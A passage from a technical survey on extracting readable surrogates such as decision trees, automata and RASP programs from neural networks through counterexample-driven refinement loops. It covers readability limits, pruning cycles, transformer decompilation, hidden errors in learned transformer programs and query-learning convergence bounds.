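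Time and difficulty depended most on the depth of the deepest leaf that a person had to visit to answer the question. A tree that refinement has made large can therefore still be easy to use for a single input. A balanced tree with 1,000 leaves for the slanted boundary takes only about ten tests per input. But a reader who wants to know what the network does in general has to go through all 1,000 leaves.

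The type of complexity in a set of rules matters as well as the amount. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to check recommendations against sets of 2, 6 or 10 lines. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed people down much more than repeated terms did. People also preferred one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next. In a follow-up, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also had people predict a system's response and judge whether a change to the input would make a suggested response wrong.

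Ordered rules are harder to read than the same number of independent rules. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) found that students were least accurate with the one method whose rules form an "else if" chain, where each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Local patches tend to produce such chains, because an exception makes sense only together with the rule it corrects. A surrogate with 20 patches may therefore be harder to follow than 20 independent rules.

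Few of these studies used a surrogate extracted from a neural network. *RuleMatrix* (2018) did, using a list of 20 rules extracted from a network that predicts diabetes. Nine participants completed 12 tasks in just under 15 minutes on average and were mostly correct, although they had an interactive display to help them. They took longer when they had to compare several rules.

None of this establishes the size at which a surrogate stops being readable. The studies of trees and rules cover roughly 2 to 20 leaves or rules, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. I would treat about 20 leaves as the largest size at which experiments support reading a whole surrogate, and a surrogate with hundreds of leaves or rules as a program that people can run and query but not read.

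### Controls and what they cost

The simplest way to control growth is to cap the surrogate's size, as TREPAN does with its limit of 15 internal nodes. A tree of that size has 16 leaves, so on the slanted boundary it would disagree with the network on at least about 3 per cent of inputs, no matter how many counterexamples the loop collected.

A penalty on size lets the data influence where growth stops. On the slanted boundary, a tree with n leaves has a disagreement of 1/(2n). If each leaf costs λ, the learner minimises

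1/(2n) + λn,

which is smallest at n = 1/√(2λ). With λ = 0.0002 the tree has 50 leaves, and with λ = 0.00005 it has 100. The penalty is as arbitrary as a cap, and its effect is harder to foresee, since the same λ gives a different size on every network.

Pruning removes parts of a surrogate that contribute little. In a doctoral thesis, Kliegr refined and pruned rule lists on 22 data sets, which cut the total number of conditions by 53 per cent on average and kept accuracy on true labels about the same. Pruning may do more harm when the aim is fidelity to the network, because a rule that looks like noise in the data may describe a real quirk of the network.

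Minimisation makes a surrogate smaller without changing any of its outputs. It doesn't help with L\*, which already returns the smallest automaton for its hypothesis, but it can help with trees that repeat the same tests in several branches, because a decision diagram can merge the repeats. To represent a network that outputs yes when an odd number of ten binary features are 1, a tree needs 1,023 tests and a diagram needs 19. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, redrew rules extracted from neural networks as diagrams. But several paths can lead to the same node in a diagram, so a reader can't tell from the node alone which conditions already hold.

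A surrogate tree can stay smaller if each test combines several features. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, so the single test "x1 + x2 > 1" reproduces the slanted boundary exactly. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov, 2022) fits such trees with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each test then uses few features, and a test whose weights are all zero is removed from the tree. Raising the penalty's strength, λ, produces a series of smaller and less accurate trees. The paper's trees copy only the last layers of an image classifier, so the features in the tests are the network's internal values, which a reader must interpret separately.

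Oblique tests are also harder to read. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred trees without them. A test on "0.7 × age − 1.3 × income" has no obvious meaning, even in a tree with only three such tests. Matching a curved boundary more closely still takes more oblique tests, though the disagreement falls faster than with a staircase, roughly as the inverse square of the number of tests.

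### How pruning can make the loop cycle

Pruning can undo a repair. The network from the discussion of patches outputs yes when x1 is above 0.5, except in two pockets. Pocket P holds 5 per cent of inputs and pocket Q 2 per cent, and the data set of 1,000 inputs has 50 in P and 20 in Q. After every repair, the loop prunes any test that corrects 3 per cent of the data or less, so it would remove a test that corrects only inputs in Q.

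| Step | Tests | Answer on q, an input in Q | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the round | 2 | wrong | 98% |
| Split the leaf that contains q | 3 | right | almost 100% |
| Prune | 2 | wrong | 98% |

The test for P corrects 50 inputs and survives, but the test for Q corrects only about 20 and does not survive. The round therefore ends with the same tree it started with. If the search is deterministic and the loop stores each input once, the next round finds q again and the loop repeats forever. Someone reading only the log would see a steady supply of counterexamples, each followed by a successful repair.

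If the search returns a new input from Q each time, the cycle ends by itself. After the eleventh counterexample, Q has 31 of the 1,011 inputs, just over 3 per cent, and its test survives pruning. The cycle ends only because the added counterexamples make Q more common in the data than it is among real inputs.

With a hard limit of two tests, the new inputs from Q don't end the cycle. The learner corrects whichever pocket has more data, so the search keeps finding inputs in Q until Q has more data than P. The learner then corrects Q instead, and the search starts finding inputs in P. From then on, the tree switches between correcting P and correcting Q every round or two, and fidelity moves between 98 and 95 per cent.

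L\* can't cycle in this way because it never merges states that it has separated. The hard check similarly keeps a tree learner from cycling. It rejects any surrogate that is wrong on a stored counterexample, so a tree that the search has refuted can't return. If the features take finitely many values, there are finitely many trees under a given cap, so the loop must end, either with a tree that survives the search or with no tree that fits every counterexample. If no tree fits, the user has to raise the cap or drop some counterexamples.

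I prefer to prune once, after the last round, instead of inside the loop. The user can then run the pruned tree on every stored counterexample and publish the failures with it. In this example, this would give a two-test tree and a note that it is wrong when x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is below 0.04, about 2 per cent of inputs. The tree and note are easier to read than a three-test tree only if there are many such exceptions and most of them don't matter to the reader.

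### Reading a curve of size against fidelity

A plot of disagreement against size can show whether further growth is worthwhile. Every surrogate on the curve should be tested on the same inputs, none of which the loop has used for fitting. Because a repair can lower fidelity, the curve should show the best surrogate found at each size. With 10,000 inputs and a disagreement near 1 per cent, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points, so smaller differences mean little.

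The useful number is the factor by which the disagreement changes each time the surrogate doubles in size:

| Factor per doubling | Likely cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | The loop has found a missing part of a simple structure | Continue |
| Steady, between 0.5 and 0.9 | The surrogate's tests can't express the network's boundary | Use richer tests, or accept a tolerance |
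| Close to 1 | New states or leaves cover inputs that are rare in the sample | Keep the smaller surrogate and list the exceptions |

For the network with two pockets, the disagreement falls from 7 to 2 to 0 per cent as the tree goes from one test to two to three. For the slanted boundary, each doubling of the leaves halves the disagreement, whatever the size of the tree. With three features, each doubling multiplies it by about 0.7, so halving it takes about four times as many leaves. You can't tell these cases apart from a single doubling, and I would want at least three before concluding that the tests are the problem.

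A flat curve needs a second measurement before the user discards the larger surrogate. The counting network's curve is flat from 7 states to 118 on its training strings, but the larger automaton reproduces mistakes such as *aca11* that the smaller one misses. A second curve, drawn from inputs similar to the counterexamples, would show whether the larger automaton also matches the network on new strings of that kind. If it does, the smaller automaton describes ordinary behaviour better and the larger one is better for finding errors. If it doesn't, the loop is only memorising the counterexamples.

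If the curve is still high at the largest readable size, as it was for the e-mail network, more rounds are unlikely to produce a readable surrogate of the whole network. Restricting the surrogate to a smaller region of inputs may still work. For the slanted boundary, a tree that covers only inputs with x1 below 0.1 needs a tenth as many strips of the same width.

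## Extracting automata and programs from transformers and language models

Most of the automaton extractors described so far were written for recurrent networks, but current language models are transformers. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one state vector of fixed length. A transformer instead keeps separate vectors for every token (a symbol, a word or part of a word), and each layer uses an operation called attention to copy information between positions. Weiss and colleagues' partition of state vectors can't be applied because no single vector summarises the string. L\* still works, since a transformer can be used to answer membership queries as easily as any other network, provided the equivalence oracle relies only on the network's outputs.

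A transformer also reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context. Over a finite alphabet this leaves finitely many possible inputs, so some DFA matches the network on all of them, and L\* with a perfect oracle would eventually find it. This guarantee has no practical value, because a two-letter alphabet and a context of 50 already allow more than two quadrillion strings, and the matching DFA need not be small.

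Language models add another complication because they output a probability for every possible next token instead of a yes or no. To extract a DFA, a user has to choose a cut-off. For example, a string could count as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens, and then the end of the string, a probability of at least 1 per cent. The surrogate then describes the model together with the cut-off. A string rejected only because its end has a probability of 0.9 per cent would be accepted if the cut-off were 0.5 per cent.

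Sorting the probabilities into classes, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, keeps more information. Two table rows then match if their corresponding entries fall into the same classes. Unlike matching within a tolerance, this always sorts the rows into clear groups, but 0.199 and 0.201 count as different. The surrogate can also be a Moore machine, an automaton that attaches an output to each state, such as the set of tokens allowed next. Adriaensen and Maene (2025) extract such machines in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*.

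### Brackets that do not match

A DFA for balanced brackets needs another state for every level of nesting, which is why the loop on the GRU could go on forever. A tree automaton avoids this by reading the string as a tree. Write *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one. Each *a* becomes a node with two branches, of which the left holds whatever is inside the pair and the right holds the matching *b* and everything after it. With □ for an empty leaf, the string *aabb* becomes

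a( a(□, b(□)), b(□) ).

The automaton works upwards from the leaves with two states, E and C:

- An empty leaf gets state E.
- A *b* above a subtree in state E gets state C.
- An *a* with E on its left and C on its right gets state E.

It accepts the tree if the root ends in state E, and rejects any tree to which these rules do not apply. Two states are therefore enough for brackets nested to any depth.

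Many trees do not follow this encoding. The tree a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) also spells *aabb*, with the inner branches swapped, while a(a(□, b(□)), □) spells the unbalanced string *aab*. The earlier learner's automatic "no" is harmless for the swapped tree, because the properly encoded tree already records the network's answer on *aabb*, but for *aab* it hides the network's answer.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* describes a hybrid learner that runs the network on the unbalanced strings and uses the answers to build the automaton. It still answers "no" to trees that duplicate a balanced string. Without that rule, the same answer would enter the table under several trees, and the learner would separate states unnecessarily. The oracle samples random trees instead of strings because an unbalanced string can come from many trees, with no natural choice among them.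 Each disagreement goes back to the learner, so this is a refinement loop.

The table compares the two learners. A probe is a query on an unbalanced string.

| Source | States: earlier / hybrid | Probes accepted, earlier learner | Probes accepted, hybrid learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known bracket-style languages | same for both | 0 of 24,228 | 0 of 24,228 |
| Accepts every string | 2 / 21 | 684 of 684 | 33,478 of 33,478 |
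| Balanced strings, with or without one stray *b* in front | 2 / 12 | 134 of 708 | 1,777 of 8,576 |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | 2 / 53 | 33 of 78 | 9,535 of 12,001 |

The transformer accepted 4,464 strings with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones, yet the earlier learner extracted exactly the grammar of balanced brackets from it. The learner made 136 queries, 78 of them on unbalanced strings. Anyone reading the resulting two-state automaton would wrongly conclude that the network checks whether brackets balance.

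The network accepted 79 per cent of the probes, but this share doesn't estimate how often it accepts unbalanced strings in general, because the probes came from the learner's own queries.

The 53-state automaton isn't a clean description of the network either, because some of its states probably come from the rule about duplicates. A one-state DFA perfectly describes the source that accepts every string, but the rule produces answers for this source that no finite tree automaton can reproduce. This happens on trees in which every opening bracket sits on the right branch of the one before, followed by a chain of closing brackets. With two or more opening brackets, such a tree never follows the encoding. The hybrid rule answers "no" if the tree has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because it then duplicates a balanced string, and "yes" otherwise. An automaton would have to compare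 two counts of unlimited size to reproduce these answers. The loop therefore could not have converged on this source, and it stopped at 21 states only because a random check found no disagreement.

The transformer also accepted most unbalanced probe strings, so its automaton probably contains similar bookkeeping. The grammar extracted from the automaton has 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicated. Publishing the two-rule grammar with a list of the unbalanced strings that the network accepts would be more informative.

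A second transformer, in which each position could attend only to earlier tokens, had learned even less of the task. It rejected every non-empty string in the sample, and both learners correctly returned an automaton with one state.

### Automata that store numbers

Prices and sensor readings form sequences of numbers, and a DFA can't have a letter for every number. Rounding the numbers loses comparisons. Rounding to whole units, for example, hides the increase from 3.1 to 3.4. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use register automata, which have finitely many states and a few registers. The automaton can store a number from the sequence in each register and compare later numbers with it. One register is enough to recognise strictly increasing sequences, because the automaton checks that each new number exceeds the stored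 one and then stores the new one.

The loop needs only the network's answers, so Hong and colleagues ran it on both LSTMs and transformers:

1. Label a sample of sequences by querying the network.
2. Search for a small register automaton that fits the labels. The search makes random changes, keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.
3. Draw 600 fresh sequences and count the disagreements between automaton and network.
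4. For each sequence on which they agree, compute whether a small change to it would flip the automaton's answer. If so, run the network on the changed sequence.
5. If the network's answer flips as well, stop and report that the network is sensitive to small changes there. If it does not, the changed sequence is a counterexample.
6. Accept the automaton if step 3 found at most 30 disagreements and step 4 found no counterexample. Otherwise add all the disagreements to the data and go back to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

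Step 4 is a useful oracle because it looks for counterexamples just across the surrogate's boundaries, where a slightly misplaced threshold would show. With a fixed number of registers, the computation reduces to finding a shortest path in a graph, so it is exact and fast. Learning took 92 per cent of the running time and checking took 2.8 per cent, whereas in the protocol experiments checking took longer than learning.

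Acceptance in step 6 means that, with 95 per cent confidence, the two models agree on at least 90 per cent of sequences from the sampled distribution. This confidence applies to a single check, and over ten rounds the error probabilities can add up to 50 per cent. Hong and colleagues give the correction, which for ten rounds raises the sample from 600 to about 1,060 sequences per check.

The experiments applied the loop to 19 tasks, with two networks per task and five definitions of a small change, for 190 runs in total. Seven tasks were simple regular languages, eleven were trend patterns such as "higher highs and higher lows" in a price series, and one was recognising the handwritten digit 1 from the average brightness of each row of pixels.

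| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Automaton accepted | 38 |
| Network found to be sensitive to a small change | 142 |
| No result after ten rounds | 10 |

The accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2 per cent of the validation sequences, with a median of 99.6 per cent. This is good agreement for such small automata, which had two to six states and one or two registers in a separate fit to the task data. But in three quarters of the runs the loop stopped when it found a weakness in the network, without producing a validated surrogate. A user who mainly wants a surrogate would do better to record the weakness and let the loop continue. Of the ten runs without a result, seven still had more than 30 disagreements in the last round, and three kept producing new counterexamples.

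### Programs that work like attention

Automata suit recurrent networks because both read one symbol at a time, but transformers differ in which languages they learn easily. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Transformers can learn the language of strings with more *a*s than *b*s, which no DFA can recognise. A two-state DFA can recognise strings with an even number of *a*s, but transformers don't learn this language in a way that generalises to longer strings. The number of states in an automaton is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a task is for a transformer.

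RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A "select" operation determines which other positions each position looks at, "aggregate" combines the values found there, and further operations compute on each position separately. Jiang and colleagues use a variant called C-RASP, which works by counting. Its program for balanced brackets has four rules:

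- Count the opening brackets so far.
- Count the closing brackets so far.
- Mark a violation wherever the second count exceeds the first.
- Accept if there has been no violation and the two counts are equal.

This program is correct at every nesting depth, while a DFA for depth eight already needs ten states.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Most work on RASP compiles programs into transformers or analyses what transformers could compute. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go the other way and start from trained transformers of the GPT-2 type:

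1. Replace each layer normalisation, a step that rescales a vector by its own spread, with a fixed linear function that changes the network's predictions as little as possible.
2. Rewrite the network as a RASP program. Every route by which information can flow through the layers becomes a separate variable. If the replacement in step 1 is exact, so is this program.
3. Prune the program. Trainable switches turn parts of it off, under a penalty on the number of parts that remain and another on changes to the predictions.
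4. Replace the remaining tables of weights with named operations, such as "select the positions that hold the same token", wherever the predictions survive the change.
5. Compare the program with the network on random inputs. The extraction succeeds if they make the same predictions at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Keep the shortest program that meets this bar.

The pruning matters because the exact program can be very long. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with one layer and four attention heads became 56 lines of code, and one with four layers of four heads each became 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. One line counts how often each character occurs, and the output is the character with the highest count.

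Some of the programs are easy to read. One copies a sequence without repeated tokens, such as *c a b*. It first labels each position with the token before it. After writing *a*, it looks for the earlier position labelled *a*, finds *b* there, and writes *b*. Researchers had already found attention heads that work this way in language models and called them induction heads, but here the pipeline produced the algorithm automatically.

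The program for brackets nested up to four deep has four lines. It averages over all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts every string. After the marker and *a a b*, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The marker occurs once, so dividing the difference between the bracket shares by the marker's share gives the depth, which is one here. The program allows another opening bracket when the depth is below four, and allows the string to end when the depth is zero.

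Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and up to four heads per layer on strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of 51 to 150 tokens. Decompilation succeeded mostly for networks that generalized to the longer strings.

| Tasks | Network handles longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Network fails on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
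| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The same pattern appeared in recurrent networks, where badly trained ones produced automata far larger than their task required. Decompilation therefore works best when the network is correct, and a user who suspects a fault is more likely to get no readable program.

This method extracts a program once and tests it by sampling, without searching for inputs on which the program and the network differ. A 90 per cent threshold leaves room for many disagreements, and choosing the shortest program above it may pass over a longer, more faithful one. The pruning can also remove a line that matters only for rare inputs, because they hardly affect the penalty. A refinement loop could fix this fairly easily by searching for disagreements and adding them to the inputs used for pruning. The search would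 have to include unusual inputs, since the pruning already covers the common ones.

### Transformers built for extraction

A program is easier to extract from a network designed for the purpose. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues introduce the Discrete Transformer, in which each variable is a single number, each attention head copies the value at one position, and each small computing unit usually takes two numbers as input. At the start of training, each head and unit blends several options, then gradually shifts to using only one.

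The extraction method tests whether each attention head always attends to the position a fixed number of places back, or always to the largest or smallest value in a recent window. It records each computing unit's inputs and outputs and runs symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula until only the input tokens remain.

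In one task the network reports whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. The extracted code multiplies and adds coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56, and looks like nothing in particular. Multiplied out, however, it gives almost exactly

x + y − 2xy,

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

The extracted programs scored 100 per cent on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99 per cent for bit addition, 98 per cent for balanced parentheses, 67 per cent for a division task and 2 per cent for a physics task about magnetic force. On five tasks with continuous values, such as the fall of an object, the typical error was below 0.01. These scores measure how well each program solves its task on test data, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the network failed to learn the task or the extraction failed to capture the network.

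Zhang and colleagues also extract once, without searching for counterexamples, though a search could help in parts of the extraction. An attention head passes their test if it follows its pattern in a large fraction of cases, so departures on a few inputs would go undetected unless they changed the test score. The method also drops heads that match neither pattern, because they did not affect the final program on these tasks.

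Their experiments also show how loosely a task determines the program. On a task about a spring, the network usually learns

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t,

but when the researchers hid the last two outputs it learned

y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}.

Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so the two agree on every sequence. A surrogate fitted only to the network's outputs could not show which formula the network uses.

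### A perfect score with 42 mistakes

In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen proposed Transformer Programs, an architecture designed to be readable. Training gradually turns weighted mixtures of options into single choices, so the trained model can be converted directly into Python code. Because the program is the trained model rewritten as code, there is no separate surrogate, and any failure is an error on the task rather than a mismatch between surrogate and model.

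The conversion is faithful only to the sharpened network. On one addition task, a half-trained network that still blended its choices got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 per cent right.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained transformer programs on nine tasks and used a solver to look for mistakes. Their clearest example is a counting task, in which the output at each position is the number of times that position's value occurs in the input, so the input 1, 5, 1, 2 requires the output 2, 1, 2, 1. The best program scored 100 per cent on its random test set, but the solver found that when the input is seven copies of the value 4, the program outputs 6 instead of 7 at every position.

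The code shows that the program counts seven correctly but makes the mistake in its final step, which chooses among the labels one to six. The training data never contained an input that required seven, so that label didn't exist.

Lee and colleagues then ran a similar program, trained with a different random seed, on all 335,922 possible inputs, which are sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It got 42 wrong, all of them inputs in which one value occurs six or seven times. A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would include none of those 42 about 78 per cent of the time, so a perfect test score is unsurprising. The missing label doesn't explain every mistake, because the program also failed on some inputs whose correct label, "six", was available.

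The researchers added training examples with counts of six and seven and retrained the whole network from five different random seeds. All five new networks were right on all 335,922 inputs. This is one round of refinement done by hand, in which people found counterexamples, worked out what the counterexamples had in common, and added examples of that type. The added examples corrected a whole family of inputs because people had diagnosed the error correctly.

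Results were worse on a harder task, listing the values in an input from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the first program answered 4, 4, 1. After Lee and colleagues added examples with tied counts and trained a larger network, the new program answered 4, 1, 1. In both cases, the part of the program they examined counted correctly, but adding the count's contribution to the scores moved a wrong answer ahead of the right one. Accuracy on complete answers rose from 16 to 58 per cent, though the test set had also changed. Each program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Although every line is legible, the researchers could explain particular mistakes but not the whole algorithm.

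Exhaustive checks quickly take much longer as inputs grow. For a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of total length seven and did not finish length eight within eight hours. Running the program on every input of that length was faster.

### Exact counterexamples between two programs

When the original and the surrogate are both programs, a loop can get exact counterexamples without listing every input. Jiang and colleagues start from a given C-RASP program and look for a smaller one that accepts the same strings. The search makes random local changes, similar to those used for register automata, until a candidate fits all the examples so far. A translator then converts both programs into a language for embedded systems, and a model checker either proves that they agree on strings of every length or returns a string on which they differ. The loop adds that string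 to the examples and resumes the search.

This loop reached a proof on 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit, in 4 to 27 rounds. Balanced brackets took 21 rounds. In a separate run without the loop, a single search on 1,000 labelled strings produced a program for the same language that was right on 99.5 per cent of held-out strings. A surrogate with high held-out accuracy can therefore still need many rounds of counterexamples to reach an exact match.

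Two limits remain even with an exact checker. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string, so the model checker may run forever on some pairs of programs. The loop also can't find an exact surrogate for a target outside the surrogate class. On languages that C-RASP can't express, such as the strings with an even number of *a*s, the best program fitted less than 80 per cent of the training examples.

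This loop involves no neural network, since the source is itself a program, but the method could still serve as the second stage of an extraction. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of their RASP variant, with rounded values and no direct use of positions, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A user could extract a program of that form from a transformer, then prove properties of it or shorten it without changing any answer. The evidence that the program matches the transformer would still come from sampling.

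### The distance to a general-purpose language model

| Work | Source | Method | Check on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* | Transformers trained on brackets | Refinement loop | Random trees |
| Hong and colleagues | LSTMs and transformers for number sequences | Refinement loop | 600 random sequences, and a search at the automaton's boundaries |
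| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers with one to four layers | Extracted once | Random inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Transformers built for extraction | Extracted once | Test data for the task |
| Lee and colleagues | Readable transformers that are themselves programs | One round of repair by hand | Solver and exhaustive runs, against the task |
| Jiang and colleagues | A given program, no network | Refinement loop | Proof by model checker |

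None of these networks is a general-purpose language model. Each learned a single task, and on most of these tasks every input has one right answer. Language models learn an enormous variety of tasks from the same text. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express an entire language model.

Large vocabularies make automata hard to extract because L\* needs at least one query for every pair of state and token. A ten-state hypothesis over 50,000 tokens takes half a million queries before any search for counterexamples. Decompilation gets harder as networks get deeper. The unpruned program for finding the most frequent character grew by an average factor of more than 60 with each extra layer. At that rate, the unpruned program for a network with 12 layers and only four heads per layer, still smaller than the smallest GPT-2, would have more than 10²¹ lines. Huang and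 colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing out the full program, but they have not shown that this works beyond four layers.

A more realistic aim is a surrogate for one narrow behaviour of a language model. Large models also contain induction heads, which suggests that some sub-programs may be simple even if the whole model is not. For example, someone could ask a language model whether a string of brackets is balanced, treat its "yes" or "no" as the answer to a membership query, and run the tree-automaton loop with a two-letter alphabet. The surrogate would describe the model's answers to that one prompt, and a different wording might produce a different automaton, so the stated input distribution would have to include the prompt. The loop would also need to include unbalanced strings, or it could return the same reassuring two-state grammar that it returned for the bracket transformer.

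## Judging whether a loop converges, and when to stop

When a refinement loop stops by itself, either the surrogate matches the network or the search missed a disagreement. Which outcomes are possible depends on whether the surrogate class contains a model that matches the network exactly and whether the oracle is complete, meaning that it finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

| | Complete oracle | Incomplete oracle |
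|---|---|---|
| The class contains an exact match | The loop ends with a match, if there is a limit on how many hypotheses can fail | The loop may end too early, with a wrong surrogate |
| The class contains no exact match | The loop has no natural end | The loop ends only when the search fails, and the surrogate is always wrong somewhere |

### Each counterexample removes a hypothesis

If the class contains N surrogates, at least one of which matches the network, and the learner proposes only surrogates that are right on every stored counterexample, then at most N − 1 hypotheses can fail. Each new counterexample rules out at least the current hypothesis, which is wrong on it, and never rules out a surrogate that matches the network. This argument fails if the learner can undo old repairs, as it does when it prunes inside the loop, because a failed hypothesis can then return.

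The number of candidate models, N, is usually too large for this bound on refinement rounds to help. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 20³ × 2⁴ = 128,000 trees that test one feature at the root and one on each branch. L\* has a far smaller bound, the number of states in the target automaton, because it uses membership queries to find which states to split.

A learner can also choose its hypotheses so that every counterexample removes at least half of the candidates. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes this method, which became known as the halving algorithm through Littlestone's work. The learner proposes a model that gives, for each input, the answer most of the remaining candidates give. If that model is wrong on some input, at least half of the candidates are wrong there too, and they drop out. After k failures at most N/2ᵏ candidates remain, so log₂ N failures,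 rounded down, are enough, which is 16 for the 128,000 trees.

The drawback is that a majority vote over thousands of trees is usually not a small tree, and it may not even be a valid model of the intended kind. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learning a ranking. If the remaining candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. A loop that has to return a readable surrogate therefore usually proposes only models from the surrogate's class, and it loses the guarantee that each counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates.

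### One input in a million

In the worst case Angluin describes, a refinement loop rules out candidates one at a time. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes on exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible combinations. The surrogate is a single rule with 20 conditions, so it also outputs yes on exactly one combination. If that is the wrong one, the oracle can return it as the counterexample, because the network outputs no there. Each query then removes only that candidate, so the loop can take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 equivalence queries. Angluin proves that adding membership queries does not lower this number.

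The bound disappears if the learner may also propose "always no". The special input is then the only possible counterexample, so one round is enough. But the oracle has to find that one input among 1,048,576, which takes about a million draws on average with random search. A search with far fewer draws would probably accept "always no", which has a fidelity of 99.9999 per cent but misses the one unusual thing the network does.

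Short rules are much easier to learn. Suppose the network's behaviour fits a list of rules with at most two conditions each, and the answer is yes if any rule applies. There are 801 such rules over 20 features. The learner can start with all of them, so at first it answers yes too often. Each counterexample is therefore an input on which the network outputs no, and the learner deletes every rule that covers it. This removes at least one rule each time, so the loop ends after at most 801 counterexamples, with no membership queries. The final list contains every valid rule of this length, including redundant ones, so it still needs simplifying.

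### Random counterexamples

The oracle in Angluin's example always returns the least helpful counterexample. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) studies an oracle that picks one at random from a known distribution. For a class of n surrogates, the worst case is still on the order of n queries, but with random counterexamples the expected number is at most log₂ n, even when the learner proposes only members of the class.

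The single-rule example shows why. A wrong rule disagrees with the network on exactly two inputs, the one the rule names and the one on which the network outputs yes. A random counterexample is the second input half the time, so the learner needs only two failed queries on average.

An oracle that samples inputs until it finds a disagreement returns this kind of random counterexample. However, these results cover only the number of equivalence queries, not the work of answering them. With two disagreements among 1,048,576 inputs, each search takes about 524,000 draws, so a loop can be impractical even if it needs very few rounds.

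Braverman and colleagues extend the result to symmetric oracles, which would return the same counterexample if the network and the hypothesis swapped places. One example is an oracle that returns the first disagreement in a fixed order, such as shortest string first. Conformance tests aren't symmetric because they depend on the hypothesis alone. For symmetric oracles, the expected number of queries is proportional to the Littlestone dimension of the class. This dimension is the largest depth d of a complete binary tree of inputs in which each of the 2ᵈ possible sequences of answers comes from some member of the class. It is at most log₂ N, and it is 1 for the single-rule class.

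These bounds assume a finite class. Suppose the surrogate has to identify one whole number out of infinitely many, and the oracle draws the number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the learner guesses 10 and the right number is 30, the counterexample is 30 only about once in a million times, and otherwise it is 10. Whatever the learner's strategy, some targets are large enough to make the loop as long as one likes. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that the average loop length is bounded again if the target is drawn at random from a distribution. That result helps little here, since nobody knows the distribution of functions that training produces.

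### When no surrogate in the class matches

If the class is infinite and contains no match, a complete oracle finds a counterexample to every hypothesis and the loop runs forever. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no DFA recognizes a language with infinitely many classes of prefixes, as Marzouk states in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020). A network that counts open brackets without limit has such a language, so every DFA merges two prefixes that the network treats differently. This is why the automata for balanced parentheses gained a level of nesting with each counterexample. The staircase trees on a slanted boundary grew without end for a similar reason.

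If the class of surrogates is finite, the loop ends when none of them fits all the stored counterexamples. These counterexamples then prove that no surrogate in the class matches the network, regardless of how the oracle found them.

Another option is to enlarge the surrogate class. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) replaces the DFA with an automaton that also has one counter, which is enough to recognize balanced parentheses at any depth. If a network counted perfectly, this loop could end with a small exact surrogate. But the method assumes that the oracle always returns a shortest counterexample, which for a network means checking all shorter strings first. If the network counted imperfectly, the surrogate would again gain states to describe the errors.

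### Why no oracle is complete for every recurrent network

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer program with unlimited memory. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, use this to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they compute the same function. Their proof builds on a 1995 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, by which a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, one step per token. The network computes a signal that is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at every other step. The rest of the proof is short:

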